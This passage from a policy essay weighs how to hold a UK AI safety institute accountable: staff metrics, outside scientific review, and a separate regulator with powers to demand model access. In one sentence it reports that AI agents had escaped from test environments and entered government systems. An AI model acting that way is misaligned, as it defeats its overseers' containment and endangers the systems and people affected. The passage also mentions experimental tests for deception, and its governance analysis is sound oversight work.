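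The IMF's evaluators noted that detailed records take time and money. An institute may also have good reason to hide the size of its biological weapons team, but it could combine sensitive subjects under one heading. Relabelling is a bigger problem, because the same incentive that draws staff into testing would tempt a director to describe testing as alignment. Staff figures also measure only effort, so they would not show whether a team had spent the year on a bad idea.

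Outside scientific review is meant to judge the quality of the work. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that Congress's audit office examine the new centre after three years, and that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, study its scientific rigour. It also asks for yearly reports to Congress on "key performance metrics". These metrics could undo much of the good done by the reviews, because the director would be judged on the numbers every year but on the science only every few years.

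Honig describes another way to hold people to account. Ruth Levine, then a programme director at the Hewlett Foundation, asked how well her staff had reasoned about the risks and possibilities of a grant, rather than whether she would have made the same one. A panel could similarly ask alignment researchers whether an experiment could have answered its question and what they learned when it failed. Reviewers would probably agree on this more easily than on which of two proposals is more promising, where safety researchers agreed barely more often than chance. But the reviewers would still come from a small field in which many people work for AI companies or hope for a grant. A legislature that distrusts an institute is also unlikely to accept a panel's judgement in place of numbers.

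### A regulator separate from the testers

The remaining option is to give legal powers over AI companies to a different body from the one that studies their models. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among them, nobody had the legal power to demand access to a model or halt its release, companies didn't have to report incidents, and nobody independently verified their safety claims. The MPs made recommendations on all ten, calling for targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety.

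They gave two main reasons. The first was that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anything will happen if the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. The second was that the public won't adopt AI it doesn't trust, especially after AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems. The committee had begun its inquiry in October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

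In the summary of its report, the committee says that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable, and that research institutions should inform the decision. It also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that the institute has relied on. The summary does not name the body that should hold the new powers. The Tony Blair Institute paper says more explicitly that the institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The paper's contributors disagreed about whether Britain needed a new regulator soon or only later. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, had told the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

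If a separate regulator could order a company to provide its models, the company could no longer punish the institute for an embarrassing finding by withholding its next model. Separation would also let the institute try uncertain methods, such as experimental tests for deception, without having to defend them in court. Companies might still become guarded with the institute's researchers if everything they shared went to the regulator. Under the paper's proposal, the institute would share relevant information with regulators, so the law would have to specify which findings it must pass on.

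A regulator would also need experts, and it would recruit from the same small group as the institute. If it hired too few, it would ask the institute to run its tests. If the help were free, Downs would expect those requests to use up the institute's spare time. If the regulator paid for each test, the institute could hire more testers, but the payments would reward measurable work, which draws effort away from research. The regulator could avoid both problems by buying routine tests from private firms, while the institute worked on the methods those firms use. The paper favours a market of this kind. The regulator should choose the firms itself, since a company that picks and pays its own tester has a strong incentive to pick a lenient one.
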